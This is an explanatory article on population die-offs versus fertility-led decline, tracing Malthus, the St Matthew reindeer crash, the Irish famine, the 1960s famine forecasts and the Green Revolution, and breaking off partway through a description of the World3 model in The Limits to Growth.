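# Will Human Population Growth End in a Die-Off? The Collapse Predictions of the 1970s and What Happened

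## What a population die-off is and how it differs from decline

A die-off is a large, fast fall in population caused by a rise in deaths. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970 and has more than 8 billion today. Around 1970, a number of ecologists and computer modellers expected this growth to end in a die-off. They argued that the population would exceed what the Earth could support, and that famine, pollution or resource exhaustion would then reduce it.

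A population can also shrink because people have fewer children. In a fertility-led decline, births drop below deaths while people at each age survive as well as they did before. Japan's population has been falling this way since about 2010, and its people live longer than almost any others. A fertility-led decline and the start of a die-off could look much alike on a graph of total population, so it helps to know the cause of each.

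### Malthus's argument

The claim that growth must end in extra deaths goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who published the first version of his essay on population anonymously in 1798. He wrote it against the hope, then in fashion, that human society could perfect itself. It runs roughly like this:

1. People cannot live without food.
2. Sexual desire is a fixed part of human nature, so people will go on having children.
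3. A population that nothing holds back grows by a constant ratio. Malthus put the doubling time at 25 years, on the evidence of the United States.
4. Food supply can grow at best by a constant amount in each such period.
5. So population always presses against food, and something must be holding it down.

Nine doublings take 225 years. Over that time the population would go from 1 to 512 and the food from 1 to 10.

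The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Malthus based on his judgment of how far anyone could plausibly improve the land. The exact arithmetic does not matter much, since any limit on food eventually leads to the same conclusion. The more important questions are how soon population reaches that limit and whether people change their behaviour first.

The 1807 edition of Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* explains what limits population more carefully than summaries of him usually do. Lack of food is the ultimate check, but except in famines it acts through other checks. Malthus sorted the checks into positive ones, which shorten life (epidemics, war, extreme poverty, bad nursing of children, famine), and preventive ones, which reduce births, chiefly by delaying marriage. In 1798 he had traced every check to vice or misery. In the preface to the second edition,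 of 1803, he announced a check that was neither, and said he had tried to "soften some of the harshest conclusions" of the first. He called the new check moral restraint, meaning late marriage and chastity until then. He disapproved of contraception, the means by which most birth rates later fell.

Malthus also wrote in the 1807 text that the two kinds of check "must vary inversely as each other", so a country where people have few children can have few early deaths. He therefore allowed that a population could stop growing without a catastrophe, though he doubted that many would do so.

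Malthus usually described a population that fluctuates slowly near the limit of its food supply, not one that crashes. In his typical case, a country's food supports eleven million people and its population rises to eleven and a half million. Wages fall, food prices rise, and the poor put off marriage. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to clear and improve more land until food catches up, and the cycle starts again. Famine appears in the 1798 essay as a last resort, when war and disease have not killed enough people. The die-offs predicted in the 1970s required a population that could first grow far past its limit.

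### Growth and its limits

Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage each year. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. A population doubles in about 70 years at 1% a year and in about 35 years at 2%. Malthus's doubling time of 25 years corresponds to 2.8% a year.

No population does this for ever. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote down the simplest way for growth to slow, the logistic equation:

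dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support indefinitely. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The population adds the most people per year when it is at half of K. As N nears K, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. The graph is a flattened S. One can at least try to estimate K for reindeer from the pasture, but K for people depends on technology and on how much each person consumes, so any figure for the Earth's human carrying capacity depends on assumptions about both.

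The logistic equation has the brake respond at once. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson gave it a delay, so that growth today depends on how crowded the environment was τ years ago. The outcome then turns on r multiplied by τ:

- Below about 0.37, the population still levels off smoothly at K.
- Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it rises past K, falls back below it, and settles down after a few shrinking swings.
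- Above 1.57, the swings never die out.

Overshoot is growth past carrying capacity. The faster a population grows, the shorter the delay in its response to limits that will cause it to overshoot. For a herd growing at 28% a year, a delay of only a year and a half is enough. For a human population growing at 2%, about the world's rate in the late 1960s, it takes a delay of nearly two decades to cause overshoot and nearly eight decades to cause permanent swings. A society could well take two decades to notice a problem and act on it, so a mild human overshoot is quite conceivable.

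A collapse requires more than a delay, and happens most readily when the overshooting population also reduces the carrying capacity, K. Old forests, deep soils and groundwater build up over centuries, and a population can live above its permanent limit for some time by depleting them. Once they are gone, the environment supports a smaller population than it would have if growth had levelled off earlier. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the best-known forecast of the period, produced collapse in a computer model by combining delays with this kind of damage.

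### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The standard animal example of overshoot comes from St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 128 square miles in the Bering Sea. On 20 August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer there as reserve food for the crew of a radio-navigation station. The crew soon left, but the reindeer stayed, with a thick mat of lichen to eat and no wolves to hunt them. The biologist David Klein later visited the island three times and reported his findings in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968).

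| Summer | Reindeer | Per square mile | Average yearly growth since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 0.2 | |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 10.5 | 34% |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 46.9 | 28% |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.3 | |

At 34% a year, the herd was doubling about every two years and four months. Estimates of how many animals reindeer range could safely carry ran from 13 to 18 per square mile, and by 1963 the island held around three times that many. Klein measured the effects of this crowding. Adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957 and males 43% less, and the lichen mat on the old winter range, which would once have been 8 to 12 centimetres deep, seldom exceeded one centimetre.

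In 1966 he found skeletons all over the island. The marrow cavities of the long bones were hollow, a sign that the animals had used up their last fat, and the size of the unborn calves among the remains showed that they had died in February and March 1964. The 42 survivors included one male, with stunted antlers, and no young. The herd later died out.

Klein blamed a combination of four things: lichen that the herd had already stripped, too many animals competing for what remained, their poor condition going into winter, and extreme snow. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), think the snow alone was enough. They traced the apparent fall in calf numbers in Klein's data to a comparison with the wrong 1957 sample. The corrected figures show about 60 calves per 100 cows in both years, which is hard to reconcile with a herd already short of food.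 They argue that running out of food causes a decline over several years, not a 99% loss in one. They also point to caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, where 68% died in the winter of 1973–74 at a density of 0.04 per square kilometre, too low for crowding to have been the cause.

These are good points, and the calf correction does remove one of Klein's signs of approaching trouble. But weather alone does not easily explain Klein's comparison with Nunivak Island, where the St Matthew animals came from. Nunivak had its deepest snow in 20 years that same winter, and many reindeer died there, but the herd did not collapse. Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed the storms, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* recounts. They concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the St Matthew animals off from food that was already depleted. That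 combination seems the most likely explanation. It makes St Matthew a weaker example of pure overshoot than its fame suggests, because the herd might have declined more slowly in a run of mild winters.

Klein did not treat the crash as a general law. Reindeer on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, had apparently settled at about 4,000. He thought crashes were most likely on small islands with harsh winters, where only food regulated numbers. Reindeer also cannot look ahead and decide to have fewer offspring, an ability Malthus called peculiar to man.

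### How Malthusian was the human past?

For most of history, people lived in something like the world Malthus described. The plague of 1348–50 killed between a third and a half of England's population. Labour became scarce and land plentiful, and over the next century or so labourers' real wages roughly doubled. Then the population recovered, and by the late sixteenth century most of the gain had gone.

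Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, looked for the same pattern across countries between the years 1 and 1500. If Malthus was right, a place with better land or better tools should have ended up with more people and about the same standard of living, because the extra food would have fed extra children. Consistent with this, they found that technology and land productivity clearly affected population density but had no statistically significant effect on income. The density result is more reliable, because income figures for the year 1000 are rough reconstructions, and rough data can hide a real effect. Country studies they cite add some support. In England between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and in Sweden a little later, higher incomes went with more births and fewer deaths.

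A Malthusian economy, in this sense, is one where extra output leads to a larger population. It can stay poor for a thousand years without a population crash. Sudden disasters did happen, though, and the Irish famine is the best documented in modern Europe.

### Ireland, 1845–52

By 1845 the poorest third or so of Ireland's population lived almost entirely on potatoes, with a grown man eating four to five kilos a day. That autumn a fungus-like blight reached the island. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda writes in *Ireland's Great Famine* that the blight destroyed about a third of the 1845 crop, nearly all of the 1846 crop and most of the 1848 crop. About one million people died, an eighth of the population. In some western counties a quarter died, while parts of the east coast lost very few. The total is an informed guess, because Ireland had no civil registration of deaths at the time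 and in many homes death and emigration left nobody to report the losses.

Typhus, typhoid fever and dysentery killed far more people than starvation did. Literary Hub's *How Potato Blight Made Ireland into a Country of Emigrants* attributes perhaps 10% of the deaths to starvation.

It is unclear whether the Irish famine was an example of Malthus's positive check. Ó Gráda describes growing population pressure and deepening poverty among the landless before 1845. But the blight struck potatoes across Europe and did not kill on this scale anywhere else. British policy contributed to Ireland's higher death toll. Ministers were determined that Ireland should pay for its own relief, and some saw the blight as a divine remedy for overpopulation. The belief that a die-off was inevitable made the government less willing to prevent it.

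Ireland had almost 8.2 million people in 1841, according to IrishCentral. The 1851 census counted 6.6 million, which Literary Hub says was around two million fewer than ordinary growth would have produced. Deaths account for only about half of that gap, and emigration accounts for the rest.

### Births, deaths and the test

Nobody emigrates from the world as a whole, so world population changes only through births and deaths. Three measures help to separate them.

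The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at today's rate for each age. Demographers calculate it by adding up the yearly birth rates of women at each age from about 15 to 49. Because it uses the rates of a single year, it may not match the number of children any actual woman has over her lifetime.

Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation replaces itself. It is about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young, and slightly higher for the world as a whole. The rate is above 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

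Population momentum is growth that continues after fertility has reached replacement, because many people are still young. If a country has one million grandparents, two million parents and four million children, and every generation from now on only replaces itself, the population will keep growing for two generations. In the first, the grandparents die, the parents become grandparents, and the four million children grow up and have four million children of their own, so the total rises from seven million to ten million. A generation later it is twelve million. Momentum can also prolong decline, since a country with few young people can keep shrinking after its fertility recovers.

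A die-off can be recognized by a rising death rate, and a fertility-led decline by a falling birth rate. However, the crude death rate, which is deaths per thousand people, rises whenever a population ages, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same. Japan's has about doubled since 1980, while life expectancy there has risen by several years. Identifying a die-off therefore requires death rates at each age, or life expectancy, which combines them.

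During the Covid-19 pandemic, the world had about five million more deaths in 2020 than in 2019, and 2021 was worse, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). Life expectancy dropped sharply, as it would at the start of a die-off, but world population kept growing through both years, and by 2022 life expectancy was back to roughly its 2019 level. China's population, by contrast, has probably peaked and begun to fall, after many years in which women had too few children to replace their own generation.

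## The famine forecasts of the 1960s and what happened to food supply

In the late 1960s world population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than at any time before or since. Death rates had fallen quickly in Asia, Africa and Latin America after the Second World War, while women there still had five or six children each. At 2% growth, harvests had to double within 35 years just to keep food per person at its existing, inadequate level.

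India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the grain harvest fell by about a fifth, from 89 million tonnes to 72 million. The United States sent India roughly a fifth of its own wheat crop in 1966. President Lyndon Johnson released the shipments a month or so at a time because he wanted India to reform its farming. In the eastern state of Bihar, relief work seems to have prevented mass deaths, though historians disagree about how many people died. Several of the best-known famine forecasts date from these two years or just after, and India is the main example in most of them.

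### The doomsday equation

A stranger population forecast, published a few years earlier, was not about food. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

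In the logistic equation, growth slows as a population gets larger. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted this for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which can only compete with each other. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment and might grow faster as a result. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

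N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N = C / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, C is another constant, and t₀ is the year in which the bracket reaches zero and N goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. An exponential curve gets very large but never becomes infinite, while a hyperbolic one does so on a definite date.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted them best:

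- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- C = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday gives the approximate population. The population also doubles each time the remaining time halves, so in 1960, with 67 years to go, the doubling time was about 34 years. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the remaining time, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 0.50.) Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the population would have been doubling every six months.

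Here is what the equation gives for later years, next to UN estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error | Yearly growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% too low | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 12% too low | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% too low | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 12% too high | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 3.4 times too high | 14% |

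The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the equation's predictions looked remarkably accurate until around 1993. That is a fair description of the totals, but the close match around 1990 was partly luck. In the 1960s the real population grew at about 2% a year, against 1.5% in the equation, so it moved ahead of the curve. Real growth then slowed while growth in the equation accelerated, and the curve caught up in about 1994. By then the equation needed growth of about 3% a year, around twice the real rate.

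The equation's assumption that a larger population grows faster had failed much earlier. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) dates the break to the mid-1960s, when that link began to weaken. The total kept rising close to the curve for decades afterwards, partly because there were so many young people, so the growth rate showed the change earlier than the total did.

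Little in the paper suggests that von Foerster and his co-authors expected the world to end. The thirteenth of November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), and an estimate uncertain by five and a half years either way can't justify naming a day. They noted that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. They also ran the equation backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

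In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) found from von Foerster's papers that people were originally going to "choke" to death on the predicted day. In the published version, they are "squeezed to death." Von Foerster also wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* was about to print, and had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

*Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall published in *Science* in autumn 2026, covers the early success and eventual failure of von Foerster's model. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the original paper with him, complains that Birchenall missed its humour. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate a fixed model, and to persuade people to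 curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

Rocha's reading fits the end of the paper, where von Foerster and his co-authors propose a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, since its authors wanted births to fall. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. MacEachern found a letter to von Foerster from a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia who had read about the paper in 1960. She told him that overpopulation would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted.

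### Who predicted famine, where and when

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that technology would keep feeding everyone. In the late 1960s, several writers argued that it would soon fail to do so.

*Famine 1975!* (1967), by the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that by about 1975 the hungry countries would need more grain than the American surplus, the only large reserve, could supply. The Paddocks reasoned that population growth in the poor countries would continue whatever governments did, because the parents of the next generation were already alive. They also thought new seeds, irrigation and fertiliser would take too long to prevent the shortage.

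The United States would then have to choose whom to feed. The Paddocks proposed triage, the battlefield practice of sorting the wounded. They classed India, Egypt and Haiti as beyond saving and wanted to send them no food. They thought that Libya and the Gambia would survive without help, and that Pakistan and Tunisia should receive food because it might save them.

Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, reached far more people. Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, and his book sold more than two million copies. He praised the Paddocks' triage plan. Critics and defenders of Ehrlich often talk past each other because the book contains both flat claims about the future and invented scenarios. The flat claims include these:

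- Hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A later edition says the 1970s and 1980s.
- Nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate".
- At least 3.5 million people, mostly children, would starve in 1968, and this was "a mere handful" beside the numbers a decade later.
- India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980.

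One passage, on pages 36 and 37 of the first edition, is more cautious. Ehrlich says that optimists expect the present misery to last for perhaps two more decades, while pessimists expect massive famines "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thinks most of the evidence favours the pessimists and that people should plan as if they were right. A reader could take this as an uncertain forecast, but Ehrlich expresses no such doubt in the prologue, which is the part most people quoted.

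The scenarios come in a separate chapter. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that Ehrlich offered them as "possibilities, not predictions", so it would be wrong to count them as failed predictions. They include food rationing in the United States and a fever that kills 120 million people. Even the most hopeful of the three had perhaps half a billion people starving, as Gizmodo recounts, and Ehrlich challenged his readers to think of a more optimistic one. The scenarios at least show the range of futures he took seriously, and the actual outcome was well outside it.

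Ehrlich also argued for population control even if his forecast was wrong. If he was right, he said, it would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed and housed. This argument only works if the measures do little harm, but Ehrlich was willing to use compulsion where voluntary methods failed.

Garrett Hardin, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made a more theoretical case in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He described a pasture open to everyone. Each herdsman gains the full value of an extra cow and bears only a small share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought that children in a welfare state were like the cows, and that freedom to have them would "bring ruin to all", but he gave no date for this.

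His two essays on "lifeboat ethics", both from 1974, are more specific. Rich nations are lifeboats with a few spare seats, and the poor are swimming around them. If the boats take everybody on board, they sink. Hardin applied this to food aid through what he called a ratchet:

1. A poor country's population grows past what its land can support.
2. A bad harvest comes. Without help, extra deaths bring the population back down.
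3. With food from abroad, the deaths do not happen and the population goes on growing from the higher level.
4. The next emergency is larger, and eventually no donor can cover it.

Hardin's ratchet is Malthus's positive check plus the claim that charity makes the eventual die-off worse. The argument assumes that birth rates stay high after aid saves people. Hardin's example was again India, where he warned that aid might let the population grow from 600 million to 1.2 billion in 28 years, or by 2002.

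### What happened to the harvests

For a year or two the Paddocks seemed to have got their date right. Bad harvests in 1972 led the Soviet Union to buy enormous amounts of American grain, world stocks fell, and the price of wheat roughly tripled by early 1974. Governments held an emergency World Food Conference in Rome that November. But output recovered, prices fell back, and the shortage did not return on the same scale.

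Food supply grew faster than the forecasts assumed mainly because of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties together with fertiliser and irrigation. Traditional wheat is tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heads become so heavy that the stalks fall over, which ruins the crop. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheat with a short Japanese type to get stiff, short stalks that could carry heavy heads. Because he grew two generations a year in different climates, the new wheat also did well in many parts of the world. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines bred a similarly short rice, IR8, and released it in 1966.

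In 1966, while forecasters were predicting famine, India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and is now well over 100 million. Ehrlich had said India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980. The population took a couple of years longer than that to grow by 200 million, but India did feed the extra people. By the end of the 1970s it needed little imported grain, and it is now the world's largest rice exporter.

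Global cereal yields also rose, from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to more than 4 tonnes in the early 2020s. Farmers now grow over three times as much grain as in 1961 on only slightly more land, for a population 2.6 times as large. Average food supply per person rose from about 2,200 kilocalories a day to nearly 3,000. Much of the extra grain goes to animal feed and biofuel, so the amount people eat has risen less than the amount farmers grow. Intensive farming also depletes groundwater and pollutes rivers.

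Ehrlich and the Paddocks dismissed the optimists even though the new wheat was already growing in Indian fields by 1968. But Indian yields had barely changed for decades, and it was reasonable to doubt that millions of small farmers would change their seed within five years. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the Green Revolution had given people a breathing space of perhaps three decades, and that this would not be enough unless population growth slowed too.

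The Paddocks' triage list did badly. Egypt, which they would have abandoned, has more than three times as many people as in 1967 and a food supply well above the world average, though it imports about half of its wheat. Haiti is the only place on the list where hunger is still very widespread, and gang violence is a major cause. India passed 1.2 billion people several years later than Hardin feared. It had kept receiving aid, and by then its life expectancy was more than 15 years higher than in 1974. Hardin's ratchet did not operate because Indian families were having fewer than half as many children.

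### Famines since the forecasts

Ehrlich's claim about the world death rate is his easiest to check because it does not require deciding who died of hunger. The UN estimates that there were about 13 deaths a year per thousand people in the late 1960s and about 10 per thousand two decades later. Life expectancy rose from about 56 years in 1970 to about 61 in 1980. These figures show no sign of a die-off beginning in the 1970s, when he expected one.

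Famine deaths are harder to count because governments hide them, wars interrupt registration, and most victims die of infections rather than starvation. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Decade | Famine deaths | Largest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | more than 15 million | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | about 3 million | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, the Sahel |
| 1980s | 1 to 1.5 million | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
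| 1990s | 1 to 2 million | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | a few hundred thousand to 3 million | Congo (very uncertain) |
| 2010s | under 1 million | Somalia, South Sudan |

The World Peace Foundation, a research centre that catalogues large famines, estimates that they killed an average of over 900,000 people a year from the 1870s to the 1970s and about 75,000 a year in the decades after 1980. Ehrlich's figure for the 1970s was therefore at least fifty times too high.

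The worst famine of the century took place shortly before these forecasts. Between 1959 and 1961, about 30 million people died in China, by mid-range estimates. The government had forced farmers into communes, seized grain on the basis of greatly exaggerated harvest reports, and kept exporting it. Outsiders learned the scale of the famine only in the 1980s, when demographers could work from Chinese censuses. The forecasters therefore didn't know that a disaster on nearly the scale they feared had already happened, and population growth had little to do with it.

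As the forecasters expected, the famines of the 1970s and 1980s involved bad weather in poor and crowded places, but a bad harvest alone was usually not enough to cause mass death.

In Bangladesh, floods in 1974 destroyed part of the rice crop and put farm labourers out of work. Traders and better-off families stocked up on rice, and its price rose sharply. The United States held back food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. The official death toll was 26,000, but some estimates exceed a million. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen showed that there was more food grain per person in 1974 than in the years on either side of it. The people who died were mainly labourers who could no longer afford rice. Sen concluded that famine means some people cannot get food, which can happen whether or not there is enough of it.

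The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had a severe drought from 1968 to 1974. This case fits the Malthusian account best, because herds had grown during wetter years and then ran out of pasture. A common estimate is 100,000 deaths, though it rests on weak evidence. In Ethiopia, Emperor Haile Selassie's government concealed a famine in the province of Wollo in 1972–74, and the scandal contributed to his overthrow. A second Ethiopian famine killed between 400,000 and a million people in 1983–85. There was a drought, but the military regime, which was fighting rebels in the north, also bombed markets, requisitioned grain and forced hundreds of thousands of people to move south.

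Population pressure surely made all these places more vulnerable to some extent. But Bangladesh now has well over twice as many people as in 1974, and Ethiopia more than three times as many as in 1984. If population size were the main cause of famine, famines in these countries should have become larger, yet Bangladesh has not had one on the scale of the 1974 famine since then.

Ehrlich did not accept that he had been badly wrong. In 2008 he told Publishers Weekly that the Green Revolution had gone better than he expected. In a 2009 essay, he and his wife Anne, who had helped write the book, conceded that its scenarios had been far off but argued that it was too optimistic overall because it left out threats such as climate change. They estimated that hunger and related disease had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968. *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile article in the Washington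 Examiner, quotes him as saying in 2015 that his language had not been "too apocalyptic".

The figure of 200 to 300 million is more plausible than it may sound. Roughly 17 million children under five died each year around 1970, and about 8 million died in 2009. Health agencies link nearly half of such deaths to undernutrition, which makes a child more likely to die of measles or diarrhoea. Over 40 years, that adds up to more than 200 million deaths. But Ehrlich had predicted that starvation would increase sharply, whereas these deaths were already happening when he wrote and became less common over the period. This defence replaces his prediction with a claim about how much hunger already existed.

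Famine has come back in the 2020s. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the scale used by the UN and aid agencies, an area is in famine when at least 20% of households have almost no food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or from hunger and disease together. In August 2024 experts confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region, where the army and a rival paramilitary force had been at war since April 2023. Famine spread to other camps and, by late 2025, to the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli, both under siege.

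Experts confirmed famine in Gaza City and its surroundings in August 2025, with more than half a million people in the most extreme category of hunger. Israel's government rejected the finding. It had blocked all supplies to Gaza for about eleven weeks that spring and restricted them afterwards. More food came in after the ceasefire of October 2025, and by December the experts no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. Farmers worldwide harvested a record cereal crop that year.

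Chronic hunger, meaning too few calories over a long period, affects many more people than famine does. UN agencies estimated that 673 million people were undernourished in 2024, or 8.2% of the world's population. Around 1970 the figure was about 900 million in the poor countries alone, roughly a third of everyone living there, though the comparison is approximate because the methods have changed. The global share rose during the Covid-19 pandemic and fell slightly between 2022 and 2024. In Africa it was still rising, and more than one person in five there did not get enough to eat.

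## The Limits to Growth: how a computer model produced collapse

Ehrlich, the Paddocks and Hardin argued that population would outrun food in poor countries. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), the best-known forecast of collapse from those years, also covered industry, minerals and pollution. It used a computer model to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100. Every run that let population and industry grow freely ended in collapse, though not always for the same reason.

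### The Club of Rome and the MIT team

The Club of Rome commissioned the study behind *The Limits to Growth*. The Club began in April 1968, when thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and officials from ten countries met in Rome at the urging of Aurelio Peccei, an Italian manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti. They thought that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and similar problems were so interconnected that governments could not solve them one at a time. In 1972 the Club still had only about seventy members, none of them in public office.

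In the summer of 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed the Club a computer model of the whole world. Forrester had developed system dynamics, a way of simulating systems in which effects feed back on their causes, often after a delay. He had already applied it to companies and cities. He published his world model in *World Dynamics* (1971). His colleague Dennis Meadows then led a team of 17 that built a more detailed version, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Donella Meadows, a scientist married to Dennis, worked on the population sector and was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*.

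The book came out on 2 March 1972 at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, as Hecox recounts in *Limits to Growth Revisited*. It was a short account for the general public, without the equations. The team published those in 1974 in a technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, so for two years most readers had the conclusions without the model.

### Five sectors and two growth loops

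World3 has five sectors: population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them. The computer works out the state of each sector at one moment, uses the links to calculate how each will change, and repeats this until the simulation reaches 2100.

The model treats the world as a single place, without countries, trade or politics. It has one population with average characteristics, one resource that represents all metals and fuels, and one class of long-lived pollutants, such as lead, mercury and DDT.

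Growth comes from two feedback loops. In the first, more people have more babies, who grow up and have babies themselves. In the second, more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building more factories. Deaths slow the first loop, and machinery wearing out slows the second. Around 1970, births far outnumbered deaths, and industry was adding machinery much faster than it wore out. World population was growing by 2.1% a year and industrial output by 7%, a rate that doubles output every ten years.

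The other three sectors set the limits. The world has at most about 3.2 billion hectares of land fit for farming, and farmers were already using the better half. Resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, an assumption Meadows and colleagues considered optimistic. The environment can break down some pollution, but more slowly as pollution builds up. Industry helps people live longer by supplying fertiliser, machinery and hospitals, but it also uses up the resources and produces much of the pollution.

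### How World3 calculates births

WorldDynamics, an open-source reconstruction of the model, lists its equations with page references to the 1974 report. The one for fertility is

births per woman = (1 − E) × M + E × D

M is the number of children a woman would have without birth control. It is 12 where life expectancy is 60, and lower where people are less healthy. D is the number of children that parents want, including extra births to make up for children who die. E is the effectiveness of birth control by any method, including abortion and abstinence. If M is 11, D is 4 and E is 90%, women have 4.7 children each, which is close to the actual world average around 1970.

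E depends on how much a society spends on family planning, after a delay. It is 75% with no spending and reaches 100% at about three dollars per person a year. To get D, the model starts from a base of about four children and multiplies it by three factors:

- **Past industrial output per person.** The poorest societies want 25% more children than the base figure, and those with an output of $800 per person, half the American level of the time, want 25% fewer. Richer societies than that want no fewer still.
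- **Recent changes in income.** Parents have as many children as is normal in their society only if income is well above its average of the past few years. If income is steady they want 30% fewer, and if it is 20% below that average they want half as many.
- **Life expectancy as people perceive it.** Where many children die, parents have extra ones. They add about 20% where life expectancy is 50 and 60% where it is 20.

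The first and third factors act with a long delay, set at 20 years in *Human_Fertility*, Wolfram's software version of this part of the model.

Meadows and colleagues took their explanation of the first factor from the economist J. J. Spengler. As a country industrialises, schooling, child labour laws and pensions reduce what a child contributes to the family, and raising one costs more. People take a generation or two to adjust. So the team expected birth rates to fall with development, whereas Hardin's ratchet depended on them staying high.

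*The Limits to Growth* assumed that birth rates would not fall very far. With income growing by 2% a year and a life expectancy of 70, couples in even the richest society in its model, World3, want about 2.5 children. That was reasonable at the time, since the American fertility rate in 1970 was about 2.5, but most rich countries are now nearer 1.5. Couples in World3 want more than enough children to replace themselves for as long as incomes grow, so population is practically certain to keep rising until something pushes up the death rate.

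### What happens to births when income falls

In World3, a fall in income lowers desired family size almost at once, because parents compare their income with that of the past few years. Over the following decades, delayed effects push it up again, as people gradually return to the family sizes of a poorer society and notice that more children are dying, and as spending on family planning dwindles.

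This example uses the model's own tables and assumes that the effectiveness of birth control is complete until the collapse, then drops to its lowest level.

| Stage | Output per person | Life expectancy | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $800, steady | 70 | 2.2 |
| Early in the fall | Falling 5% a year | 70 | 1.7 |
| Some decades later | $200, steady | 40 | 5.1 |

A long collapse in World3 therefore tends to raise births per woman as well as deaths, and population falls only because deaths rise by more. In Malthus's terms, the positive check causes all of the decline, and the preventive check weakens just when it would help most. This is a strong assumption, based on comparing rich and poor countries at a time when economies were growing. Such a comparison is weak evidence of how people who had been rich would behave as they became poor.

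### How World3 calculates deaths

The model starts with a life expectancy of 28 years, roughly the figure for a society with just enough food and no medicine. It multiplies this by four factors, so a severe failure in any one can cause a die-off however favorable the others are.

- **Food** has a factor of 1 at subsistence, about 230 kilograms of grain a year per person, and only 1.4 at five times that amount. Below subsistence it falls in proportion, so a population with half the food it needs has half the life expectancy.
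- **Health services** can double life expectancy if a society spends $100 a year per person on them. They also take about 20 years to have their full effect.
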